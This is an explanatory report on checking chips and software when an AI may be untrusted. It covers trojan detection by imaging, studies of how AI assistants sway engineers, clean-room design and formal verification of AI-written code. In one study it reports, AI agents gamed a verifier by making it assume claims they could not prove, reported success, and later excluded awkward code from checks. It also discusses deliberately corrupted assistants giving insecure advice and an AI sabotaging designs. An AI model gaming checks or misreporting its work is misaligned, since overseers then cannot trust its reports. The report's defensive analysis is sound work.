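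*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) sorts checks for hardware trojans (hidden malicious changes to a chip) into four groups: imaging, design-stage checks, sensors built into the chip, and statistical comparison of electrical measurements. Electrical measurements are faster than detailed imaging and can leave the chip intact, but they are worse at locating an added circuit. Imaging can locate one if the tester has a trusted layout or reference image.

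### Four chips under an electron microscope

In the best-known public test of imaging, Puschner, Moos and colleagues compared four real chips with their layouts (*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, 2023). Each chip came from a different manufacturing generation. The industry labels these generations in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean finer features.

One group of researchers made ten changes to the layout files for each chip because they could not alter the finished silicon. This produces the same kind of mismatch as altering the chip would. The other group did not know what had changed or where. It removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer and used software to compare each cell with a reference image of that cell type.

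| Generation | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough images for a person to check by hand. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms, and on the 28 nm chip a single hair could hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum. The researchers expected a clean room and a better microscope to help.

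This result is impressive, but the changes were at random places. A real attacker would choose which cells to change, and might need to change only two or three. The chips were also small and old by today's standards. The researchers photographed less than one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip in 36 hours. At that rate, one microscope would take about five months to cover a processor of 100 square millimetres. The newest processors also have much finer features than the 28 nm chip.

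### Cells that look the same

The three misses could have come from poor images or from cells that actually look alike. To find out which, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. They focused on vias, the small vertical connections that appear as bright dots from the back of a chip. For each type of cell, they combined 50 examples when that many were available and kept only the dots that appeared in most of them, which removed most of the noise and dirt.

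They then compared cells of the same width that do different jobs, lining up each pair's dots as well as possible:

similarity = matching vias / all vias in the two cells, counting each match once.

For example, if 12 vias match and 4 do not, the similarity is 12/16, or 0.75. A score of 1 means that the two cells cannot be told apart by their dots.

Most pairs were easy to tell apart. The average score was about 0.36 in the three older generations and 0.5 at 28 nm. But five pairs at 28 nm, one at 90 nm and one at 40 nm scored exactly 1, and better photographs of the same kind would not separate them. The closest pair at 65 nm scored 0.97. Most of the closest pairs were opposites, such as XNOR, which outputs 1 when two bits are equal, and XOR, which outputs 1 when they differ. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in newer generations, although they had only one 28 nm library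 to judge from.

To see how much this matters, they prepared layouts of Ibex, an open-source RISC-V processor. Swapping two cells in the 28 nm version, or three in the 65 nm version, made the processor treat every program as having the highest privileges. They did not manufacture either version, but existing images of the same cells indicated that this kind of inspection would have missed the changes. The demonstration was also crude, because the fault would become obvious as soon as an ordinary program tried something forbidden.

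Dorschel and colleagues also used the dots to repeat the 2023 search for replaced cells, and found all 24. False alarms fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nm and from 343 to 91 at 28 nm. They rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm, and from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nm, where the software misidentified bright blemishes as vias. The researchers therefore recommend using both methods.

Their remedy for the identical pairs is for designers to tell the synthesis and layout programs not to use the nine cell types involved. In a trial at 28 nm, this increased the chip's area by only 0.013 per cent and its power use by only 0.022 per cent. An attacker at the factory could still insert one of the forbidden cells, but no cell in the designers' layout would look just like it.

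Both studies assume that the finished layout is trustworthy. Dorschel and colleagues explicitly exclude disloyal employees, corrupted design programs and malicious licensed blocks. Their method therefore checks the factory and the delivery of the layout file. If an AI had put a trojan in the Verilog, the chip would still match its layout, just as a rebuilt copy of xz would match its source.

### Looking inside with X-rays

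X-rays can show the inside of a chip without removing it layer by layer. In 2019, a team led by researchers in Switzerland and California sent a beam through a tilted, rotating chip and computed a three-dimensional picture from how the rays scattered. The resolution was 18.9 nanometres on a chip from the 16 nm generation, according to the journal Engineering. Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2020) later showed that such pictures correctly reveal which wires connect to which, information a tester needs to recover the circuit.

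The method is slow. After a 30-hour overview, the team spent 60 hours on a close-up of an area 40 micrometres square. At that rate, imaging a processor of 100 square millimetres, which contains 62,500 such areas, would take more than 400 years. The researchers suggested that a stronger X-ray source could cover an area 300 micrometres square in three hours at a coarser resolution of 50 nanometres, which would reduce the total to between four and five months. They also had to grind the back of the chip down to 20 micrometres, and they needed a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays.

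Resolution and speed have improved since. In 2024 a Swiss team used a related method to reach a resolution of 4 nanometres, fine enough to see individual transistors in a commercial 7 nm chip. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that the data took 40 hours to collect, and that an upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory cut this to one hour.

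Imaging chips without a synchrotron is less advanced. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes an instrument at NIST built around an electron microscope. It scanned about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip in just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours using the team's previous detector. The resolution was 75 to 80 nanometres, which is enough for that chip's 160-nanometre wires but far too coarse for a recent processor. The researchers had also thinned this chip, leaving only six layers of its circuit. They think the industry has "no great options" for fast, non-destructive imaging below 500 nanometres in its own laboratories.

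One way to check a manufactured chip against its design is to reconstruct the netlist from images of the chip and test whether it is logically equivalent to the designer's. This test compares what the two circuits do, so it ignores harmless differences in shape. According to an article from ASM International, a society for materials engineers, the approach is good for medium-sized designs, but formal methods tend not to scale well to larger ones.

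### Changes that are hard to see or trigger

A trojan can be inserted without altering the shapes in a chip's layout. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how each transistor conducts. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues showed that changing the doping of a few transistors could weaken a random number generator without changing any wire or cell outline. The weakened generator still passed its built-in tests.

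In 2014, other researchers showed that an electron microscope can expose such trojans by revealing differences in doping. Dorschel and colleagues accept this, but expect that making uniform images of this kind across a whole chip would be costly and difficult.

In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated A2, a hardware trojan that processor tests could miss. These tests mostly check ones and zeros, whereas A2 used an analogue circuit, which responds to gradual changes in voltage. The circuit could be as small as a single gate and stayed inactive until an unlikely sequence of events occurred. Wheeler notes that one employee at a chip factory could have planted it.

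Testers would be unlikely to produce that sequence by chance, so passing a long series of functional tests is weak evidence that a chip has no trojan like A2. Imaging is more likely to find A2 because the trojan adds circuitry to the chip. Puschner and colleagues found all 16 of the cells added in their experiment, even those on the 28 nm chip, but those cells weren't designed to avoid detection.

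### Open designs and open tools

An open design removes Wheeler's legal obstacle. Anyone may read the Verilog for Ibex, run it through a synthesis program and find out what each part of the circuit is for. Some factories' cell libraries are also open. In 2020 Google and the manufacturer SkyWater published one for a 130 nm process, a generation introduced around 2001. With such a library, outsiders could calculate from the files which cells look alike, which Dorschel and colleagues mention as a cheaper alternative to photographing a chip.

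Open tools make it possible to repeat the steps between the text and the layout. Design Conductor used OpenROAD, a free set of layout programs, and Krishna and colleagues promise to publish the processor's source and the scripts for rebuilding its layout. Outsiders could then check, without access to the agent, whose internal design is mostly secret, that the layout came from that source. The rebuilt file may still differ from the original, because a GDSII file normally records the date on which a program wrote it.

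Chip design tools are ordinary software, so the same checks apply to them. Debian distributes Yosys, a free synthesis program, and its rebuild service covers that package. An equivalence checker, preferably one that shares no code with Yosys, is still needed to check that Yosys translates a particular circuit correctly, because a rebuild that matches the distributed package does not establish this.

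Diverse double-compiling can check the compiler that builds these tools. Gabriel Somlo of Carnegie Mellon University set out a plan for this in *Toward a Trustable, Self-Hosting Computer System* (2020). His plan uses the test to establish that a C compiler is clean, builds open design tools with it, and uses those tools to put an open processor on an FPGA, a chip whose circuit the owner can set after buying it. The finished computer can run the same tools, so its owner has the source of both the processor and the programs that made it.

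An FPGA also makes a targeted trojan harder to plan, because the manufacturer does not know which circuit the owner will load or where on the chip its important parts will be. But the owner still has to trust the FPGA itself, and manufacturers do not normally publish a layout to compare it with.

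## Influence that reaches the design through people

An AI can influence a stack indirectly even if engineers do all the work by hand. The engineer working on the electronic lock might take the five-minute delay from a chatbot, learn from it how burglars guess codes, accept its claim that guessing is the main danger, or install a library it recommended.

Researchers have studied all these kinds of influence, but not always on engineers. The experiments on libraries and secure coding concern software directly, while those on essay writers and Go players are only analogies. They show that an AI can change how people think, but not how much this happens in software design.

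### The libraries and languages that models favour

Library recommendations are easy to study because researchers can give a model the same request many times and count the answers. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks without naming a library. NumPy, a library for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not use it. No model used more than 39 different libraries across all the tasks.

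The researchers also asked for the initial code for five projects that need speed or close control of the machine, such as a trading platform. The models used Python, a relatively slow language, in 58 per cent of cases. They never used Rust, which is fast and prevents many memory errors. The languages the models recommended were a poor guide to the ones they used, so an engineer who asks for a recommendation may be steered differently from one who asks for a program.

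Those models are now old. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests in real projects, again without naming any tools. Its choices were sometimes nearly uniform. According to Amplifying's *Tech Directory*, which lists the results, the agent picked GitHub Actions in 93.8 per cent of 162 choices of a build service and Stripe in 91.4 per cent of 70 choices of a payment service. Across the whole study, however, its most common single answer was to write the component itself, which it did in 12 of the 20 categories. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports that the newer Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 do this about 21 per cent of the time, compared with 11 to 14 per cent for earlier models. Amplifying sells such measurements, so it has an interest in making them seem important.

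An agent influences a component directly when it writes it, and indirectly when an engineer installs a library, such as Stripe's, on its advice. A bill of materials will list the library but not the reason for choosing it. The engineer might have chosen Stripe without any advice, since it is popular with people too.

There is some evidence that AI changes what developers install. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) links greater use of AI to trying more new libraries. The researchers repeated the analysis on data from before generative AI tools appeared and found no significant link, which makes it less likely that the developers who later used AI were already more inclined to try new libraries. But the result does not show whether an AI recommended the libraries they tried.

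Agents seem cautious about adding libraries to existing projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined 26,760 proposed changes and found that only 1.3 per cent added new dependencies, which were mostly tools for testing and development. A model's preferences probably matter more at the start of a project, before anyone has chosen a language or a main library.

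An AI can affect a team's choice of technology without recommending anything. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) proposes that teams consider how well AI models can write code for each technology. A team that followed this advice might pick a language because models write it well, even if nobody on the team had asked a model which language to use.

### Writing secure code with an assistant

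*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The experiment had 47 participants, some of them students.

Two experiments from 2026 did not find the same loss of security. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked 44 professional developers to do one task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. The tasks were to set up an encrypted connection and to let a program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers produced a working program with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it. Copilot made no significant difference to security.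 No solution to either task was fully secure, and no developer, with or without Copilot, made the encrypted connection check that the server's certificate matched the server's name.

Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, had 159 developers build a small web application. One group used no AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one used the paid version. The researchers gave each working program a point for every one of five common weaknesses it avoided:

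| Group | Working programs | Average security score (out of 5) | Stored passwords insecurely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47 of 53 | 1.81 | 40.4% |
| Free Gemini | 41 of 53 | 2.07 | 17.1% |
| Paid Gemini | 50 of 53 | 2.26 | 20.0% |

The differences in average score could have arisen by chance. Experience had a clearer effect, since developers who had been programming for longer wrote more secure code. Stronger models have since replaced the ones used in both experiments.

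These results mostly concern direct influence, because the developers could put the assistant's code into their programs. Any effect on what the developers thought about is closer to indirect influence. Mousavi and colleagues told all 44 participants that security would be assessed, yet only two deliberately raised it with Copilot. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) studied professional engineers at work and found that they shift their thinking about security from writing code to reviewing it. An engineer who works this way may examine the dangers in the AI's design without asking whether a different design would have avoided them.

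None of those assistants was trying to do harm, but researchers have also tested assistants that were made to give insecure advice. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025), 76 freelance developers wrote code to store passwords, most of them with an assistant rigged to suggest MD5, an outdated method. Of the developers who were warned about the assistant's insecure advice, 32 per cent still accepted a weak suggestion, often with confidence. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) likewise found that professional developers wrote less secure code with a deliberately corrupted assistant.

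In another password experiment, described in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) found that explicit security instructions could lead developers using AI assistants to produce secure results. Such instructions can help with a careless assistant, but a malicious one could ignore them.

### Opinions that change without copied words

The clearest experimental evidence of indirect influence comes from a study of short essays. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggested continuations from a model that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Those who saw suggestions were about twice as likely to argue for the model's side as those who wrote alone, although they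 wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

Their opinions changed too. In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of the people who had used the favourable model called social media good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The difference between the groups' average answers was small, at 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of the answers' spread) for the favourable model and 0.19 for the critical one. Most participants did not notice that the model was one-sided or think that it had influenced them.

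Several of the same researchers repeated the experiment with other topics and 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that opinions in the first part of the study moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. They moved even among the roughly 30 per cent of participants who accepted none of the suggested words, so a search of those participants' essays for AI-written text would have found nothing. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect than seeing them while writing.

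Warnings before or after the task did not help in that study. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Warnings did help in a simpler experiment, in which people judged whether images contained more dark or light cells. According to *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people who had used a faulty AI later got 24 per cent of the affected images wrong without a warning and 15 per cent with one. People who had never used the AI got 6 per cent wrong. People may find it easier to guard against a wrong answer they can check than against a one-sided argument.

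An AI can also narrow a person's choices without persuading them of anything. *Reactive Writers* (2026) draws on 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions with an opinionated assistant. The writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, and they felt fully in control, but the assistant had selected the ideas they considered. An engineer who carefully chose the best of a chatbot's three designs for the lock could be in the same position.

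An experiment in visual design supports the same conclusion. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024), 60 people sketched ideas after seeing an example. Those who used an AI image generator stayed closer to the example and had fewer and less varied ideas. However, drawing differs from designing software, and nobody in these writing and drawing experiments had to make a working product.

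### What Go players learned

Professional games of the board game Go make it possible to study how experts learn from an AI over a longer period. DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated a world champion in March 2016, and strong Go programs became available to players soon afterwards. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a Go program simulated 10,000 continuations. They then compared the chance of winning after the player's move with the chance after the program's preferred move.

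The quality of human play in Go had changed little in 66 years, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory. Players also left familiar sequences of moves earlier in the game, and their new moves improved more than their familiar ones.

The players did more than memorise the programs' moves. About 60 per cent of their moves differed from the program's choice, and these moves improved too. So did moves made well into the game, when almost every position was one nobody had seen before. The players seem to have learned something general and applied it in their own way. An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), suggests that they learned from seeing a program's reasoning and not just its moves.

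If engineers learn the same way, a chatbot's explanation could affect designs that the chatbot never saw and would not have produced. Comparing an engineer's design with the AI's suggestions would not reveal this influence.

Go is also unusually easy to study. Professional games leave a record of every move, strong programs appeared at a known time, and a program can estimate how each move changes the chance of winning. Shin and colleagues point out that people's decisions in other fields often go unrecorded. Even in Go, they could show that play had changed overall, but not which of a particular player's moves were due to an AI's influence.

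### Clean-room design

Companies sometimes need to prove that their engineers did not draw on a particular source. Copyright protects the text of a program but not the ideas behind it, and someone who independently writes similar code has not infringed. Clean-room design is the established procedure for showing that a program was written independently.

Clean-room design uses two teams. The first studies the existing product and writes a specification of what it does. A lawyer or another reviewer checks that the specification contains none of the original code. The second team, whose members have never seen that code, writes a new program from the specification. The teams communicate only in writing, and the company keeps the specification, the messages, the drafts, and the second team's statements about their previous work.

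Such evidence helped the Japanese chip company NEC defeat a claim of copying in *NEC v. Intel* (1989). In the 1980s NEC sold processors that could run programs written for Intel's. Intel accused NEC of copying its microcode, the low-level code inside a processor that carries out each instruction. NEC could not deny having had access to Intel's microcode, because its engineer had studied it. It therefore had an outside engineer who had not seen that microcode write a new version under clean-room conditions. The new version resembled Intel's in many of the same places as NEC's original did. The judge accepted this as strong evidence that the hardware left little choice about how to write those parts, and ruled that NEC had not infringed.

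The comparison was persuasive because the code was short and the hardware tightly constrained it. If there had been many good ways to write it, two independent engineers would probably have written different versions, and a difference would have been weak evidence of where NEC's came from.

Clean-room records list what the company gave the second team, but not everything the team's members remember. An engineer may have read similar code in an earlier job and forgotten where. Companies try to avoid this by choosing people unlikely to have seen the original code. Phoenix Technologies, which made a compatible version of the IBM PC's firmware in 1984, gave the job to a programmer who had not worked with Intel's processors.

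Engineers who had never learned anything from an AI would be much harder to find. When Jost and colleagues asked their 159 participants which AI tools they commonly used, only one answered "none". An engineer who had never used a chatbot could still have learned from colleagues, articles or code that an AI had influenced.

The procedure also allows ideas to pass between the teams, which is the purpose of the specification. This is harmless in a copyright case because copyright doesn't protect ideas, but a certificate against indirect influence would have to exclude ideas as well. If the first team took the lock's five-minute delay from a chatbot and put it in the specification, the second team would build it into the lock, and the records would show that everyone had followed the procedure.

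### An AI-written compiler called clean-room

In February 2026, Anthropic applied the term to a program written by an AI. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of Rust, which cost just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux 6.9 for three types of processor, and it passes 99 per cent of most compiler test suites.

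Carlini called this a clean-room implementation because Claude had no internet access during the work. The agents could not look up another compiler's source code, but critics replied that the model had already learned from existing compilers. An anonymous commenter on Slashdot's *Sixteen AI Agents Built a C Compiler From Scratch* wrote that its training had included "the entirety of GCC". The commenter gave no evidence, but the claim is plausible because GCC's source has been public for decades. Another commenter said that somebody had already published a C compiler in Rust.

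The critics are right to object to the term "clean room." In a traditional clean room, nobody who had studied GCC's source could join the team writing the new code. Disconnecting the agents prevented new access but did not remove what the model had already learned in training. The model also cannot reliably report what it has read, though an engineer might be able to.

The agents also used GCC itself. When all 16 got stuck on the same fault in compiling the Linux kernel, Carlini had GCC compile most of the kernel's files and the new compiler do the rest. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the new compiler had compiled. This did not expose GCC's source, and testing against a finished product is compatible with a clean room. But GCC's behaviour helped determine which faults the agents found and fixed, so GCC influenced the new compiler even if the model remembered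 none of GCC's code.

Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler project, reviewed the result. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) quotes his judgement that it resembles a "competent textbook implementation" and his question about where learning ends and copying begins. The resemblance alone cannot answer that question because, as with NEC's microcode, similar code may come from copying or from the nature of the task. Compiler textbooks also teach the same methods that GCC and other compilers use. There is no copy of Claude that has never learned from a compiler, so nobody can have one repeat the job for comparison.

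For a customer worried about an untrusted AI, the roles are reversed, because the engineers have learned from the AI. Disconnecting them from the internet would not remove what they have learned.

### Why nobody can trace the rest

Records of contact between engineers and AI systems are usually incomplete. Even in a controlled experiment, Mousavi and colleagues lost the chat histories of six of their 44 participants, because Copilot did not keep a conversation after the developer closed it. The researchers still had screen recordings, which few companies would have. A saved conversation also leaves out how the provider had set up the model that day. *Playing with the dials of belief* notes that outsiders know little about how providers choose these settings or how often they change them. The disclosure rules that some software projects have adopted cover AI help with a particular contribution,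 but not everything its author has learned from AI.

Even a complete record would not show where an idea came from. The lock's engineer might have read about a five-minute delay in a manual, heard of it from a colleague who had asked a chatbot, and then seen it in a chatbot's answer. The log would contain that answer, but the engineer might have chosen five minutes without seeing it.

Settling the matter would require knowing what the engineer would have done without the AI. Experiments can be used to estimate only the average effect. In the social media experiment, 35 of every 100 people who wrote alone said social media was good for society, compared with 45 of every 100 who used the favourable model. If the model pushed nobody the other way, it changed about 10 people's answers in every 100. But nobody can tell which 10 of the 45 they were, and asking them would not help, because most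 did not believe the model had influenced them.

A company usually designs a product once, so it lacks even this average. It could ask a second team to design the lock without AI, but the two locks would differ for many other reasons. People without experience of AI are also becoming hard to find, and some participants in experiments use it even when told not to. Jost and colleagues had to exclude seven people from their no-AI group for using it, and Mousavi and colleagues excluded five of 49 participants for rule violations, including suspected AI use.

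### What isolation still achieves

A company can still reduce AI's influence on its designers even if it cannot measure what remains. Companies use clean-room design, even though nobody can inspect an engineer's memory, because separating the teams removes the easiest way to copy. Keeping designers away from AI during a project would likewise prevent it from suggesting designs, framing problems or recommending libraries.

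This matters most for deliberate sabotage, because an AI can tailor bad advice to the lock only if somebody tells it about the lock. What the engineers learned from chatbots in earlier years could still affect their work, but it would usually be general knowledge from an AI that didn't know about this product. The protection would be weaker against an AI that gave everyone the same bad advice, such as always recommending a delay that was too short.

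Logs of sources would also help if a model later turned out to be corrupt. Investigators could find the decisions that designers made after consulting it and examine those first, even if the designers had copied nothing. The investigators would miss any consultation that a designer did not log.

The experiments suggest that telling people not to use AI is not enough. Jost and colleagues excluded seven people, more than a tenth of the no-AI group, who admitted in a survey that they had used it, and others may have used it without admitting it. A workplace with no connection to any AI gives stronger evidence that people worked without it, just as disconnecting Carlini's agents gave better evidence than instructing them not to look anything up.

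However, isolation can slow development. In the Gmail task, developers without Copilot took an average of 62 minutes, compared with 23 minutes for those who had it, and fewer than half of those without it produced a working program. Developers without AI also did not write significantly more secure code in either of the 2026 experiments. A company that isolated its designers would be protecting itself against a hostile AI, but could not count on fewer ordinary mistakes.

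## Checking what a component does whoever made it

A company can accept a component from an untrusted AI if it can check what the component does without relying on the AI's claims. It then doesn't have to trace where the component's ideas came from. The strongest check of this kind is formal verification, a machine-checked proof that the component meets its specification.

### A proof about one small function

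Suppose the electronic lock has two reasons to make a user wait, a run of wrong codes and a low battery. Each sets a delay in minutes, and the lock should apply the longer one. The lock's maker writes a specification for a function longer(*a*, *b*):

1. The result is at least *a*.
2. The result is at least *b*.
3. The result is either *a* or *b*.

An untrusted AI supplies this program:

`longer(a, b) = if a ≥ b then a else b`

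It also supplies a proof, which deals with the program's two branches separately:

| Requirement | If *a* ≥ *b*, the result is *a* | Otherwise *b* > *a*, and the result is *b* |
|---|---|---|
| At least *a* | Every number is at least itself | Follows from *b* > *a* |
| At least *b* | This is the branch's condition | Every number is at least itself |
| Either *a* or *b* | It is *a* | It is *b* |

The AI finds the proof, and the checker only has to test it. The checker has a short list of rules, such as "every number is at least itself", and tests whether each step applies one of them correctly and whether the branches cover every case. If the AI had claimed in the first branch that *b* ≥ *a*, no rule would have allowed that step, so the checker would have rejected the proof. The maker doesn't need to trust the AI. The proof also covers every pair of delays, while a tester could try only some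 of them.

The value of the proof depends heavily on the specification, though. If the maker had forgotten the third requirement, a program that returned *a* + *b* would also have passed, because delays are never negative. A user with two five-minute delays would wait ten minutes, even though the proof was correct.

Proof checkers can verify proofs that are too long for anyone to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a proof of that theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Claude wrote it largely on its own in 11 days. Mathematicians needed months to verify Andrew Wiles's original 129-page proof.

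### From 20 person-years to a few weeks

Until recently, people had to write such proofs by hand, so few programs had them. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. Its developers proved that its C code does what its specification describes. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the proof at about 20 person-years of work and 200,000 lines.

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C source specifies. It took about three person-years and 42,000 lines. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

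There is good evidence that this work was effective. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found that every one sometimes produced wrong code, but in CompCert they found such errors only in parts that the proof didn't cover.

AI has sharply reduced the effort formal verification takes. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs took a few weeks and run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

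The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to part of a library. Anthropic expressed the expected outcomes of these tests as properties of the compiled programs, and Claude wrote the proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out what the proofs cover. For each of 239 entry points, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that a programmer wrote into the code). This holds under several conditions:

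- The input is smaller than 64 MB.
- The program runs as a single thread, from a binary that includes everything it needs.
- The processor is a RISC-V chip, and both it and Linux behave as the project's model describes.
- The program has a fixed amount of memory.

Within these limits the guarantee is far stronger than any test, since nobody could try every input of up to 64 MB. But the limits are considerable. Most computers and phones don't have RISC-V processors, so the proof doesn't cover the binaries they run. Nor does it cover library functions that no entry point uses. Claude patched some libraries before proving them, and for those the proof applies only to the patched version. Most importantly, the property only rules out crashes and similar failures, so a library with a back door that accepted a secret password and then exited normally would still satisfy it.

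Google DeepMind proved properties closer to what users care about. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents verify the unmodified library behind the Signal messaging protocol. One of the properties is forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. The proofs have about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, which people have to trust. That is far less to read than the proofs, but still a lot to read closely.

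### Mistakes in the specification

Correct proofs do not guarantee that a specification is right. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) reports having AI agents write and verify security software in SPARK, a language designed for verification. The verifier confirmed 49,280 claims about the code, but one program still swapped two values when it calculated the keys for an encrypted connection. When the program connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the connection seemed to start normally, but the first encrypted packet came out wrong. The proofs had missed the error because nobody had specified the correct order of the values.

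Another program encoded messages correctly only for the smallest of several key sizes. It passed every proof and, at that size, the standard tests. Only tests at the larger sizes exposed the fault.

These were honest mistakes, but the agents also cheated. When one agent could not prove some claims, it inserted commands that made the verifier assume them, and reported success. Philipp caught this on review and forbade it. Agents then began excluding awkward code from verification. An automatic rule could not ban this because some programs legitimately need to exclude code.

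Someone other than the untrusted AI therefore has to write, or at least review, the specification. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) warns that if an agent writes specifications as well as proofs, a verifier's approval doesn't establish that the proven claim is the intended one. Its system, CryptoProver, starts from top-level requirements and a trusted library that the agent cannot change. It completed one full verification in 11.4 hours for about $467. As proofs get cheaper, reviewing specifications becomes the larger part of the job. *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026) calls this review the most prominent remaining challenge.

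Some proofs are about a copy of the program. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, used AI agents to rewrite functions from the standard Python interpreter in Lean and prove theorems about the copies. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, but did not prove that the two were equivalent. This worked well for finding bugs and led to 418 bug reports. However, a theorem about a copy applies to the original only if the copy is accurate, and an untrusted author could look for an input on which they differ.

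### The checker, the compiler and the hardware

Kleppmann argues that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it. In *Prediction* (2025), he describes the checker as a small, verified program that would hardly ever accept an invalid proof.

This is broadly right, but people have to use the checker carefully. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug that made a false proof of the theorem appear to pass in Lean. Lean's logical definition of a text operation and its faster compiled version gave different answers for one extreme input, and a user could prove anything from that contradiction. The proof used a feature that relies on the compiler as well as on Lean's kernel, the small core that checks each step. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's list of the proof's assumptions showed that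 the proof relied on the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days.

Many verifiers are riskier because they pass hard questions to a solver, a large program that may simply answer that no solution exists. Nobody can judge such an answer by looking at it, so some solvers also produce a certificate. For example, suppose a solver reports that no values of *x* and *y* satisfy all four of these statements:

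- *x* or *y*
- *x* or not *y*
- not *x* or *y*
- not *x* or not *y*

The first pair can hold together only if *x* is true, but then the second pair would require *y* to be both true and false. A certificate lists these steps, and a small checker can follow them without searching for an answer.

In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents build verified checkers for such certificates, usually two for each format, and found errors in five existing solvers and three proof checkers. In one test, an early version of one new checker, with two exit commands swapped, still passed its own verification even though it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected.

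If a proof is about source code, the compiler must also be trustworthy. Philipp's SPARK programs went through an ordinary compiler, which could have introduced a fault after the proof. The Anthropic and DeepMind projects avoided this risk by proving properties of the machine code itself. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports the same kind of proof for a complete program on the type of processor most PCs use. A customer can confirm that such a proof is about the file they have just by comparing hashes.

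Even a proof about machine code relies on a model of the processor. If the real chip contains a hardware trojan, the program may not behave as proved, and only checks on the chip could reveal that.

A proof also covers only the property it proves. Suppose the lock compares codes one digit at a time and stops at the first mistake. It accepts exactly the right codes, so it meets a specification about which codes open it. But it takes slightly longer to reject a code whose first digits are correct, which reveals part of the code. Philipp's agents checked for such leaks with timing tests, which are weaker evidence than a proof.

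### Counting the author's remaining choices

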